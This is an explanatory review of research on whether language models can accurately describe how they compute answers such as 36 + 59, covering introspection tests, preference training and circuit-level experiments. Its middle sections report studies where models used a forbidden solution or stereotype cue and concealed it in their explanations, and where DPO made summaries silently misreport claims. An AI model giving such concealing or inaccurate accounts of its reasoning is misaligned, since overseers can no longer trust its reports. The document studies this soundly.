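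Kunz and Kuhlmann conclude that models imitate the explanations in their training data. Their results fit that view but don't establish it, since they did not trace any explanation back to the training data or collect human answers to the same questions. *Reading Between the Frames of Multimodal Drivelology* (2026) compares people's and models' explanations of what video clips mean. On average, 5.4% or 7.6% of the three-word phrases in a human explanation, depending on the set of annotations, also appeared in explanations of other clips, compared with 14.8% to 23.8% for the eight models. People used words such as "because" and "deliberately" more, while models used "scene" and "character" more. The models' wording is therefore not a faithful copy of human wording. Some of the difference may come from training after pretraining, which rewards things other than matching human text.

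A model's explanation can also sound human without faithfully describing how the model made its decision. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to show which changes to a text would have changed their decision. Larger models did this more faithfully and chose evidence closer to what people chose. But a prompt that guided the models with rationales made their explanations more human-like and less faithful. An explanation's resemblance to human ones is therefore poor evidence for or against its faithfulness.

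### Sarkar's argument that an explanation is just more output

In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) bases his argument on how models generate text, not on how developers train them. When someone asks a model to explain an output, the model runs again and predicts tokens that suit the request. An explanation of the mechanism would have to draw on the weights, activations or training data behind the original output. Sarkar says that if the model has no access to these when it writes, its explanation cannot reflect them. He calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they are supposed to explain. In his view, this is true even when a single prompt asks for both the answer and the explanation.

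Although an explanation is another output, attention may still carry into it some information from the process that produced the answer. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar point about people, whose brain mechanisms are just as inaccessible to the process that generates their explanations. Yet people sometimes correctly report which strategy they used. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) restates Sarkar's argument with the weaker conclusion that genuine introspection is unlikely, which is easier to defend.

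A model's explanations can also help predict its behavior. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models tried to predict how a model would behave, with and without its explanations. For the best-performing models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. This doesn't show that the models had access to their own computation, because a sensible reason for a decision can help predict similar decisions even if the model came up with that reason afterwards.

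### "How did you?" and "how does one?"

Haiku may also have misinterpreted the researchers' question. People often ask "how did you get that?" to learn or check a method, so a model trained on their exchanges could interpret the question as "how does one get 95?" and write out a standard solution in the first person.

This reading is compatible with the argument from the loss. If people answer both questions in the same words, distinguishing them does little to lower a network's loss. The two explanations predict different answers to a clear question. A model that had only misunderstood might describe its own method, whereas a model with only human explanations to draw on would still give the textbook account or invent something else.

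The simplest control is to change the wording of the question. A researcher could tell the model that she already knows the school method, that its network may add differently, and that she wants to know what the network did. If the model then described a rough path and an exact path, misunderstanding would be a good explanation of its first reply, provided that its training data didn't describe those paths.

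She could also ask about someone else: "Maria added 36 and 59 in her head and got 95. How did she do it?" If the model describes Maria's method and its own in the same way, its self-account contains nothing specific to itself. A difference in wording would not be enough to show that the model has access to its own process. Its self-account would also have to be more accurate than an outside observer's guess, as in Nisbett and Wilson's comparison.

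The most demanding control uses a procedure that no human text describes. The left-to-right method in the small transformers would have been suitable before Quirke and colleagues published it. Researchers could train a larger network to add by an unpublished method, check its circuit, and then ask it how it adds. A correct and detailed reply would be hard to attribute to imitation, because human explanations would not contain the answer.

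### Experiments that used similar controls

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, asked seven models less ambiguous questions about their own predictions. In one task, a model predicted whether a house cost more than $1.5 million from its area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. The researchers collected the model's predictions for every combination of these features, so they knew exactly where its answer changed. They then asked the model how a particular house would have to differ for it to predict the opposite.

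OpenAI's o3 always named a change that worked, but when it had to make a house expensive, it chose the largest house available in 46% of cases. That answer would be right for almost any way of predicting house prices, so it is little evidence of how o3 predicts them. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models made smaller changes, but these often failed. In a similar task about income, the average share of changes that worked fell from 97% to 36%. Across all the tasks, models found the smallest change 14.9% of the time, up from 2.9%. They seem to have understood the request but not known where their own predictions would change, so misunderstanding is unlikely to be the whole problem, at least for this kind of question.

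Most comparisons between a model and others have also provided evidence against the idea that models have special access to themselves. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) tested whether models answering without extended reasoning could tell who knew what in a simple game. They were right about a teammate's knowledge 95.0% of the time, but about their own only 61.5%. The questions were about what the model knew in the game, not how it computes. Still, such a large difference would be surprising if models always treated "you" as "anyone".

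Temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token, gives a closer test. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) suggests that a model could report its temperature by examining the style of its own text, and that this counts as introspection because a causal chain leads from the setting to the report. But another reader could examine the same text. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) therefore tested whether models judged their own temperature better than other models' temperatures, and did not find that they did. Requests for a crazy sentence also misled models, which often reported a high temperature when it was low.

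*Can LLMs Introspect?* comes closest to testing for knowledge that human text cannot supply. In an earlier experiment, researchers sorted sentences about right and wrong behaviour into two groups according to a model's internal activity. After seeing some labelled examples, the model predicted the labels of new sentences well above chance. But the labels also reflected the sentences' meaning, so the model could have predicted them from the text alone. When Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel repeated the test with labels that depended on an arbitrary pattern in the activity, accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label.

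Some results support the idea that models have special access to their own workings. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which calls the evidence mixed, describes a model that learned to predict its own behaviour better than a second model could after training on records of it. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) claims that ordinary training produces such access without explicit supervision. However, a model might predict its own answer by working the answer out, much as a person can predict what she will say to 36 + 59 by adding the numbers. That would give the model an advantage over an outsider but would not reveal which steps it had used.

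Models may need specific training to describe their own computation. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to do this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, and each model generally learned to explain itself better than other models learned to explain it. The architecture evidently permits some accurate self-description that pretraining does little to encourage.

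## Does preference training favour plausible accounts over accurate ones?

Pretraining makes a model likely to give a textbook account of addition because people write such accounts. Preference training could make this even more likely if people prefer reading them. Someone who compares two accounts of how a model added 36 and 59 can judge which is clearer, but can't see which one describes what the network did.

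### From pairs of answers to a score

After pretraining, developers usually continue next-token training on a smaller set of dialogues in which an assistant answers well. This stage is called supervised fine-tuning. In the next stage, preference training, people or models compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers often use these choices to train a reward model, which takes a prompt x and a response y and outputs a number, r(x, y).

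The usual training objective, which He, Wu and colleagues (2026) give in *RewardExplainer*, relies on the Bradley-Terry model of choice. It turns the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer response A to response B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

For each pair, the loss is −log of the probability this formula gives the response people chose. Lowering the loss raises that response's score relative to the other's.

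Suppose a user asks a model how it added 36 and 59. A textbook account scores 2.0, and an accurate but odd-sounding account of the two paths scores 1.2 (both scores are invented). The difference is 0.8, so the probability that people prefer the textbook account is 1 / (1 + e^−0.8), or about 0.69.

As in pretraining, this calculation includes nothing about the network that wrote the text. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) points out that nobody checks a model's internal states during preference training.

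Preference training can also reward honesty about the limits of a model's self-knowledge, because the formula doesn't favour plausible falsehoods as such. A third reply might be "I can't observe my own calculation, but here is a method you can check." If people liked this candour enough for the reply to score 2.4, they would prefer it to the textbook account with a probability of about 0.60. An accurate description of the computation is harder to reward, because the people comparing responses can't recognise one.

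### How a mild preference can become a strong habit

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N selection. The language model writes N responses, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. No weights change. Suppose the reward model scores the textbook account above the accurate one, but the language model gives the textbook account in only 10% of its responses and the accurate one in the other 90%. With N = 16, the user sees the textbook account whenever at least one of the 16 responses contains it, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. The size of the gap between the two scores doesn't affect this result, because selection depends only on their order.

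Developers can also change the model itself. In reinforcement learning, they adjust its weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the scores during training and works from the pairs, although developers may have used a reward model to choose them. If A is the chosen response and B the rejected one, the loss is

−log σ(β × [log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B))]), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

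Here π(A) is the probability the model gives to response A, and π₀(A) is the probability given by a frozen copy of the model from the start of this training. The loss falls as A becomes more likely relative to B than it was at the start. The constant β controls how far the model moves from the frozen copy.

If people chose the textbook account in 69% of many such comparisons, the average loss would be lowest when σ(…) equals 0.69, so β times the bracket would equal 0.8. With β = 0.1, the bracket would be 8, and the odds of the model giving the textbook account rather than the accurate one would be about 3,000 (e⁸) times what they were before training. Real training may not get that far, but a preference expressed only about two times in three could in principle produce a model that almost never gives the less popular account.

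### An answer key the model must not use

Earlier work had shown that preference training can make models flatter users or write explanations that mislead hurried evaluators. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2025) examined whether reward models also favour explanations that leave out what an answer depended on. It used two tasks in which the prompt contained a useful cue and an instruction not to use it.

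In the Math Book task, the model solved a multiple-choice algebra problem and explained its reasoning. The prompt included a "math book" with three problems and solutions to two of them, including the one the model had to solve. The instruction was "Do not use the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK." In the BiasQA task, the model filled a gap with a male or female pronoun in a sentence that named a profession, such as toolmaker. The instruction was not to rely on stereotypes about professions and gender.

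To measure how much the model used the cue, the researchers also ran each question with a counterfactual prompt without the cue. They replaced the relevant solution with one to an unrelated problem, or the profession with a neutral word such as "person". If accuracy or the rate of stereotypical answers was higher with the original prompt, the cue had probably influenced the answers. Another model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, then checked whether the explanations acknowledged the cue.

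The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been instruction-trained, so they show the effect of further optimisation, not of preference training from scratch. The model already broke the rule before this further optimisation. It solved 74.8% of the problems when it could see the solution and 56.7% when it could not, but acknowledged using the solutions in only 1.6% of responses.

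With a 27-billion-parameter reward model choosing the best of 16 responses, the results were as follows:

| Measure | One response | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Math Book: correct, solution in the prompt | 75.2% | 93.6% |
| Math Book: correct, solution removed | 56.4% | 78.6% |
| Math Book: acknowledged the solutions | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| BiasQA: stereotypical, profession in the prompt | 56.7% | 72.4% |
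| BiasQA: stereotypical, profession removed | 49.1% | 51.5% |
| BiasQA: acknowledged the stereotype | 23.3% | 30.3% |

The Math Book figures are weaker evidence of growing concealment than they look. Selection also raised accuracy a great deal when the solution was missing, because the reward model tends to pick correct answers. The advantage of having the solution shrank from 18.8 to 15.0 percentage points. Acknowledgement fell only from about seven responses in 254 to about four. Still, selection left a large hidden influence in place, and hardly any of the selected explanations mentioned it.

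The BiasQA result is better evidence that selection worsens the problem. The influence of the profession grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points, while acknowledgement rose by only 7 points. However, the model used to detect acknowledgements agreed with human labels on 79% of a BiasQA sample, compared with 95% for Math Book, so the BiasQA acknowledgement rates are less certain.

### Telling the reward model what the answer depended on

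Ferreira and colleagues then gave the reward model information that it could not get from the response. If removing the cue changed the model's answer, the reward model scored the original response with an added sentence saying that the model had used the solutions or a stereotype. Under a stricter rule, they added the sentence only if the original answer was also correct or stereotypical and the answer without the cue was not.

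With best-of-16 selection and the larger reward model, the stricter rule removed 41% of the cue's influence in Math Book and 71% in BiasQA, while the looser rule removed 9% and 32%. Adding the sentence to every response had little effect, so the improvement came from information about which answers had depended on the cue, not just from the wording.

The researchers also trained the model with DPO. For each prompt, they sampled ten responses and used the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring as the chosen and rejected pair. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if it did not mention the cue and the model gave the correct or stereotypical answer only when the cue was present. The table gives the share of unfaithful explanations when the model always picked its most likely next token.

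| How the researchers chose the DPO pairs | Math Book | BiasQA |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 24.8% | 13.7% |
| 8B reward model | 25.7% | 13.2% |
| 8B reward model, stricter rule | 22.8% | 7.4% |
| 27B reward model | 27.2% | 20.8% |
| 27B reward model, stricter rule | 23.6% | 12.3% |

Ordinary DPO made little difference with the smaller reward model, but it made a larger difference in BiasQA with the larger reward model. When the researchers instead took the majority answer from 16 responses, the Math Book share rose from 27.2% to about 34% with either reward model. The BiasQA share rose from 14.1% to 25.0% with the larger reward model but fell to 9.8% with the smaller one. Preference training can therefore make explanations less faithful, but whether it does, and by how much, depends on the reward model.

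The extra information reduced unfaithful explanations in 14 of 16 comparisons with ordinary DPO. But under best-of-16 selection, it did not make the model acknowledge the cue more often. With the larger reward model and the stricter rule, acknowledgement was 1.8% in Math Book and 29.0% in BiasQA, almost the same as without the added sentence. This makes sense because the researchers attached the sentence to every response that had depended on the cue, including those that already admitted it. The sentence removed the advantage of hiding the cue without giving any to admitting it, and selection moved towards responses that hadn't used the cue.

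### Does the penalty fall on candour or on rule-breaking?

In both tasks, the prompt forbade using the cue, so a response that acknowledged using it also admitted to breaking a rule. Ferreira and colleagues tested the effect of this by having a model write correct Math Book responses with and without an acknowledgement. When the prompt contained that rule, the larger reward model gave lower scores to responses with an acknowledgement. When it didn't, correct responses scored high with or without one. No rule forbids a network from adding by two paths, so an accurate account of how it computes 36 + 59 would not incur this penalty.

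A second experiment suggests that a reward model can penalise a response for admitting what influenced it, even when that influence broke no rule. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) used GPT-4o as a reward model to score pairs of responses that gave the same answer, where only one admitted the influence of a cue in the prompt. For responses from reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, GPT-4o scored the one without this admission higher 63% to 71% of the time. Some prompts discouraged the model from relying on the cue, but the preference remained strong for two cues that came with no such instruction, one of them a professor's suggestion. Selecting shorter responses also favoured those that left out the cue. Chua and Evans had no access to the reward models that developers had used, so their result shows that a capable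 judge can have this preference, but not that it shaped the models they tested.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, uses the term "faithfulness bias" for a preference for plausible explanations over accurate ones. It distinguishes this from a preference for correct answers, since an explanation can reach the right answer by steps the model never used. But an explanation that doesn't mention a cue may be incomplete rather than false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) tested this by sampling repeatedly. When Gemma-3-4B was given a hint from a professor and had 16 attempts, at least one explanation mentioned the hint in close to 90% of cases. Extra attempts helped much less when the hints were metadata or black squares. A low rate of mentioning hints in single responses can therefore exaggerate how much a model's explanations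 differ from its reasons.

All of these experiments concern undisclosed cues, and describing an algorithm is a different problem. The solution in the math book is text that the model can read and mention. To describe the two paths for 36 + 59, a model would need information about its own computation, which it may not have. Preference training can make an accurate account rarer only if the model sometimes gives one. If Haiku never described the two paths before preference training, that training can't explain why the description is missing.

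The remedy is also harder to apply to an algorithm. Ferreira and colleagues could delete a solution or a profession from the prompt and see whether the answer changed. Deleting 36 or 59 would change the sum without revealing how the network calculates it. Researchers would have to trace the circuit or intervene on it to give a reward model evidence of whether an account of addition is accurate.

### Rewarding likeness to a tutor's explanation

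Some training rewards textbook explanations directly. Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Explanations*, trained a model for the Italian medical-school entrance exam, using past questions with step-by-step explanations by tutors. A small second network turned each explanation into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The reward depended on how close the model's explanation was to the tutor's:

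similarity reward = 4 × [cos(model's, tutor's) − cos(model's, average)]

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and lower otherwise. Explanations of exam questions all resemble one another to some degree, so the researchers subtracted the similarity to an average explanation. They multiplied the result by 4 so that most rewards fell between 0 and 1.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tutor explains 36 + 59 by column addition. A model's textbook account has a cosine of 0.85 with the tutor's explanation and 0.65 with the average explanation. The similarity reward is four times the difference, so this account gets 4 × 0.20 = 0.80. An accurate description of the two paths has cosines of 0.72 and 0.65, so it gets 4 × 0.07 = 0.28. The model also earned one point each for the correct answer, the right format and writing some reasoning first. With all three points,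 the two responses would total 3.80 and 3.28. The model wrote six responses to each question, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely.

Other language models compared the resulting explanations in pairs, and the researchers converted the verdicts into Elo ratings. The model trained for similarity scored 1554, compared with 1467 for the starting model and 1507 for one rewarded for using the same words as the tutor. In a separate comparison, its accuracy on reasoning questions was 0.581, compared with 0.580 for training with other rewards. The choice of reward therefore affected the explanations' ratings far more than the accuracy of the answers.

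Pappone and colleagues describe this as an improvement in faithfulness, but they did not check whether any explanation matched the model's computation. That is reasonable for a tutor, because a student needs a method she can use herself. It becomes a problem if the model answers questions about its own working in the same way. A developer who wants a model to explain itself accurately can choose a different reward. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah and Siegel (2026) based the reward on whether explanations disclosed factors that had affected the answer.

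### Models before and after preference training

Researchers could separate the effects of pretraining and preference training by asking a model at each stage of training how it did a silent calculation, then checking its replies against its circuits. No published experiment appears to have done this. The closest comparisons cover other kinds of explanation and self-report, and they don't show that preference training generally makes these less accurate.

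The broadest comparison, *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025), covers 34 pretrained models and their instruction-tuned versions. The researchers inserted a random word into a question and, when the word changed the model's answer, checked whether its explanation mentioned the word. In one example, calling a building "greyish" led Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to conclude that a man sweeping the ground nearby was outdoors, but its explanation did not mention the word. A model could pass this check alone by repeating the whole question, so the researchers also counted how often explanations mentioned words that had not changed the answer.

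Instruction-tuned models gave more faithful explanations on a set of common-sense questions, while pretrained models, which imitated ten human-written examples, gave more faithful ones on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Some of the difference came from length, since longer explanations mention more words, both those that influenced the answer and those that didn't. Siegel and colleagues suggest that plausible and faithful explanations often coincide on such tasks because the model answers in the sensible way. In silent addition, the model's method differs from the sensible one. In many models, instruction tuning also combines supervised fine-tuning with preference training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of either.

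Olmo 3 is a family of open models whose developers released versions from successive stages of training, which allows a finer comparison. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the models' explanations became more useful for predicting their behaviour over these stages, both in models that write out reasoning first and in models that don't. This is some evidence that the effect of preference training isn't purely harmful, but it comes from one family and doesn't show whether the explanations give the right steps.

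*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found a clearer benefit of DPO. The researchers added a pattern representing a concept, such as "bread", to the internal activity of OLMo-3.1-32B and asked whether it detected an injected thought. After pretraining and after supervised fine-tuning, the model often claimed to detect one when there was none, and its answers did not accurately distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one. False alarms fell to about zero only after DPO, and the model still correctly detected some injections.

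The researchers then repeated this step themselves, starting from the fine-tuned version and using 5,000 preference pairs. After DPO, the detection rate was 14.4 percentage points higher than the false-alarm rate. After further fine-tuning on only the chosen responses instead, it was 13.5 points lower than the false-alarm rate. Pairs from any single subject area helped somewhat, so the model apparently didn't need preferences about self-reports to improve at this kind of self-report. But training may also have taught models to deny having internal states. In Gemma3-27B, suppressing the internal direction associated with refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

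DPO had the opposite effect on a task where people could check accuracy from the text. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, asked models to summarise documents that made either an acceptable claim or an objectionable or false one. Tulu-3-70B reported the second kind as written less often than the first, by 4.2 points after supervised fine-tuning and 31.2 points after DPO. On safety-related documents, the share of summaries that silently reversed the claim rose from 6.2% to 46.9%.

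The reward model for Tulu 3 nonetheless scored the accurate summary higher in 78.6% of safety-related pairs and 97.4% of pairs on subjective topics. It therefore didn't simply reward misreporting, though it favoured accuracy least often where the models misreported most. When Zahraei and colleagues rebuilt the DPO pairs so that accurate summaries of objectionable documents were the chosen ones, the gap in their own trained model fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. These results show that the choice of pairs can raise or lower accuracy, although they concern summaries of documents rather than a model's accounts of its own reasoning.

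Only Dalton followed a model through these stages on addition with carries. The model was also from the Olmo 3 family, and he studied the steps it wrote before answering. He could read carries from its internal activity about equally well after the first and last stages, but its written steps changed more. Steps written by the final version led to more correct answers than steps written by earlier versions, whichever version read them. After DPO, the model had become more sensitive to written statements about carries, but its accuracy had not improved comparably. These results don't show whether the model's descriptions of addition done without written steps would differ between stages.

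The released Olmo 3 versions would suit that test. If the pretrained model already described carrying whenever someone asked how it had added two numbers, preference training would not be needed to explain a reply like Haiku's. If such replies became much more common after DPO, preference training would be part of the explanation. Researchers would need to prompt the pretrained model without examples that mention carrying, since it could copy them. They would also need to trace the addition circuit at every stage, because training might change how the model adds as well as how it describes adding.

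## Do explaining and executing use different mechanisms inside a network?

Pretraining and preference training can both leave a model with an explanation that doesn't match its method, but this mismatch doesn't show whether the model explains and executes with different parts of its network. To find out, researchers have to change one ability inside the network and see what happens to the other. No published experiment appears to have done this for a calculation such as addition and the model's explanation of it, but several have done something similar.

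### What an intervention would have to show

Suppose researchers disable the parts of a network that compute carries. If the network then gets 36 + 59 wrong but still explains carrying correctly, the explanation doesn't depend on those parts. But explaining might simply be harder to disrupt, since a damaged network could still reproduce an explanation that appeared thousands of times in its training data. To show a double dissociation, the researchers would also need an intervention that disrupts the explanation but leaves the sums correct.

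Explaining and executing could also use the same parts of a network without the explanation drawing on the results of the earlier calculation. If someone asks a network about the carry after it answers 95, it could work out 6 + 9 again with the same parts. Its explanation would then be no better informed than one from another network with the same parts.

In his experiment with an expert's endorsement of a wrong option, Eftekharizadeh couldn't tell from the transcripts whether the explanations had used the endorsement, so he looked for shared results inside the network. He kept the written answer fixed so that only the explanation could change, and checked for three signs of a connection.

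One sign is that a few components account for most of a hint's effect on the answer. For a different kind of hint, 24 of 476 components recovered 91% of this effect, 2.85 times as much as comparable random components. The hint's effect on the explanation was too weak to pass the threshold set in advance.

He also copied internal activity from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. This changed what the model was about to write by 0.194 on his measure. But copying activity from a run in which the expert had endorsed a different option changed it by 0.189, so nearly all of the change came from the copying itself rather than from the specific activity copied.

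Finally, he could read which option the expert had endorsed from the activity behind the explanation, with an R² of 0.94 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect. Even in the most affected model, erasing this information moved the prediction only 0.28% as far as changing the endorsement itself did, and most of that shift also appeared with scrambled labels. A smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed one of his tests, but the real edits were roughly three and twelve times as large as the two control edits, which could explain the difference.

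Eftekharizadeh concludes that a negative result shows only that a connection is "not established". This makes it hard to demonstrate that the mechanisms are separate. An edit that leaves the explanation unchanged may have been too weak or in the wrong place. Researchers need to show that the same edit changes execution and that edits of that size can change explanations.

### Does the architecture keep them apart?

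In *Comprehension Without Competence*, Zhang Zhang argues that they are separate and that this follows from how transformers work and learn. The paper calls the result "computational split-brain syndrome" and derives it in three steps:

1. A token's representation averages over all its uses. "9.11" can be a date, a software version or a decimal, so the network has no clean number to calculate with.
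2. When the network reads 43 × 78, attention can only average the tokens it has read. The feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, must therefore supply 3354, and training leads them to memorise results.
3. Next-token prediction treats a description of multiplication and a finished multiplication as two texts to continue. Nothing makes the network use one for the other.

The second step of Zhang's argument is too strong. An attention head multiplies what it reads by learned weights before adding it up, so it can do more than average the tokens' representations. Multiplying two whole numbers is also in TC⁰, a class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve. This is a standard result in complexity theory, but Zhang says that multiplication lies outside TC⁰.

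The small transformers that Quirke and colleagues trained are a further difficulty, since some of them added almost perfectly, using carries that the researchers could switch. Zhang could reply that these networks were trained only on arithmetic, and that training on mixed text makes networks handle numbers badly. That may be right, but then the limit would come from the training data as well as the architecture. The third step repeats the argument from the loss, which doesn't rule out a link.

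Zhang tested the idea on LLaMA2-7B-chat with 250 arithmetic problems, 50 for each of five operations. Each problem appeared in three wordings. For 56 × 76, one described how to multiply the numbers by splitting one of them, another was the equation "56 × 76 = 4256", and the third was a one-sentence story about a worker who makes 56 parts a day for 76 days. Zhang then plotted the model's vector for each sentence using t-SNE, a method that maps vectors to two dimensions while keeping close neighbours together as far as possible.

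The instructions formed their own clusters, away from the equations and the stories, which were closer to each other. Zhang acknowledges that t-SNE can miss important structure, but the distances between the groups' average vectors showed the same pattern, so the clusters are probably real.

These clusters provide very little evidence about mechanisms, though. An instruction, an equation and a story differ in vocabulary, grammar and length, and a language model represents such differences however it uses them. Recipes and lists of ingredients would probably form separate clusters too. Zhang attributes the closeness of equations and stories to their shared emphasis on output, which is a property of the sentences. The model also didn't calculate or explain anything in this test, because it received finished sentences that already contained the results. And because Zhang changed nothing inside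 the network, a network with either one mechanism or two could have produced the same plot.

### Same sum, different circuit

A better comparison uses the same arithmetic expressions for different tasks. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, gave five models expressions such as 2 * 1 + 3 and asked for either the result or the expression in words. For each task they extracted a circuit, meaning the connections between components with the largest estimated effect on the answer.

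The two tasks produced different circuits, even though the expression was the same. Calculating from digits and calculating from number words produced similar circuits. Kisako and colleagues also tested whether one task's circuit could do another task. They kept that circuit's activity and replaced the activity on every other connection with activity from a similar prompt that had a different correct answer. By this test too, the circuits for arithmetic and for language tasks, such as choosing between "is" and "are", were largely separate.

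So a network can use different connections to calculate an expression and to put it into words. But putting an expression into words is much easier than explaining how to calculate it. Kisako and colleagues scored only the first token of each answer, which for 2 * 1 + 3 is "two" in one task and "5" in the other. A model can get "two" by translating the first digit, without knowing the rule that multiplication comes before addition, which an explanation of the calculation would have to include.

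Circuits can differ within a single ability, so a difference between circuits isn't necessarily evidence of separate abilities. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing only the syntax, complexity or subject matter. One task was to read a list of which object is in which box and say what a particular box contains. They extracted a circuit for each variant and tested it on other variants of the same task.

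| Task | Circuits work both ways | Work one way only | Work neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the recipient in a sentence | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Finding what is in a box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs of variants | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for finding the first object in the list reproduced 93% of the model's performance on that variant but only 27% when the question was about the eighth. Nobody would call these separate abilities in the way that explaining and executing might be. If the circuits for two versions of one task can differ this much, the circuits for doing a sum and writing a paragraph about it will almost certainly differ too. A useful comparison would test whether they differ more than the circuits for two ways of posing the same sum. Addition may be a good task for this comparison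 because circuits transferred fairly well between its variants, although Rai and colleagues had only five pairs, all in one model.

A researcher who extracts one circuit for explaining and executing together might also make the opposite mistake, concluding that they share a mechanism when they do not. Rai and colleagues extracted one circuit from an equal mix of addition problems and box problems, and it reproduced 92% of performance on addition and 70% on boxes. But the circuit extracted from each task alone did not work on the other, and the mixed circuit was mostly a combination of those two.

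### Training one part of a network at a time

In *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison of declarative and procedural knowledge in transformers. They trained separate parts of a 25-million-parameter network and measured what each part learned, using two kinds of task.

The declarative task was to memorise about 196,000 sequences of 64 random tokens. The sequences followed no rule, so a good score required memory. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048, so predicting one correctly was worth log₂ 2048 = 11 bits. The first token did not count because there was nothing before it to predict it from. A perfectly remembered sequence therefore scored 63 × 11 = 693 bits, and one that the network could only guess scored 0.

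The procedural task was to explore a graph, a set of 32 points joined by lines, and list each line in the order of the search. Breadth-first search visits all the neighbours of a point before moving further out, while depth-first search follows one path as far as it can before turning back. The test graphs were new, and an answer counted only if the entire list was correct.

The network first learned the sequences and breadth-first search together. It reached 93.25% accuracy on the search and stored 3.60 bits per parameter, which is about all that such a network can hold. Peng and colleagues then froze everything except one part and trained that part either on depth-first search or on new sequences. The parts were:

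- the query and key weights, which determine where attention looks
- the value and output weights, which determine what information attention brings back
- the feed-forward layers.

Because the feed-forward layers have almost four times as many parameters as either of the other parts, the researchers also trained two reduced versions of about the same size.

| Part trained | Accuracy on depth-first search | Old sequences kept after learning it | New sequences learned, in bits per trained parameter |
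|---|---|---|---|
| Query and key | About 91.2% | 54% | 1.54 |
| Value and output | About 91.2% | 19% | 2.30 |
| Feed-forward | 90.5% | 28% | 2.80 |
| Feed-forward, reduced | 86.1–86.5% | 26% or 39% | 2.60 or 2.70 |

Peng and colleagues call this a double dissociation because attention was better at learning the procedure and the feed-forward layers were better at learning sequences. It is less strict than the kind neuropsychologists look for, since every part could learn both tasks, and the full feed-forward layers scored within a point of attention on the search. The researchers note that removing any of these parts destroys both abilities. After the network learned new sequences, it could no longer complete a breadth-first search correctly, whichever part they had trained. When they supplied the correct steps so far, it still predicted 49.0% of the next tokens correctly after feed-forward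 training, 22.8% after query and key training, and almost none after value and output training.

Peng and colleagues tested where the network stored what it had learned by resetting one part to random values, retraining the whole network and measuring how well the ability came back. Breadth-first search recovered fastest after they reset the feed-forward layers, followed by the value and output weights, then the query and key weights, and finally all of attention. Much of the procedure therefore seems to have survived outside the feed-forward layers.

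For the sequences, the researchers retrained the network on 10% and tested it on the other 90%. Random sequences can't be inferred from one another, so any recovery in the held-out 90% means that the information was still in the network and had become accessible again. When the network had relatively few sequences to memorize, retraining recovered 42.45% of the held-out memory after a query and key reset, 35.39% after a value and output reset, and none after a feed-forward reset. The feed-forward layers apparently stored the sequences, and attention was needed to retrieve them. This would explain why training the value and output weights on a new procedure did so much harm to old memories. Mixing 1% of the old sequences into that training raised their retention from 19% to 75.52%.

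The pattern was similar in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small pretrained model, on more realistic tasks.

| Part trained | Predicting a program's output | Learning new facts | Old facts kept after learning to predict output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query and key | 29.4% | 1.0% | 67.2% |
| Value and output | 29.2% | 30.0% | 33.0% |
| Feed-forward | 21.1% | 92.2% | 6.8% |

Attention also did better than the feed-forward layers at turning a conversation into a software command (55.6% and 53.5% for its two parts, against 41.3%) and at answering from a passage that contradicted what the model had learned (91.7% and 94.5%, against 80.7%). The difference in learning facts may partly be due to size, because this model's feed-forward layers have far more parameters than its attention weights, and the comparison did not include a reduced version of those layers.

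These are good results about memory and skill, but memorising random sequences isn't explaining a procedure. Unlike a random sequence, an explanation of breadth-first search has a structure that the network can use to predict the next word, applies to graphs the network has never seen, and describes the procedure that the network itself carries out. Peng and colleagues never asked a network to describe a search, and the facts they taught Qwen were answers to trivia questions.

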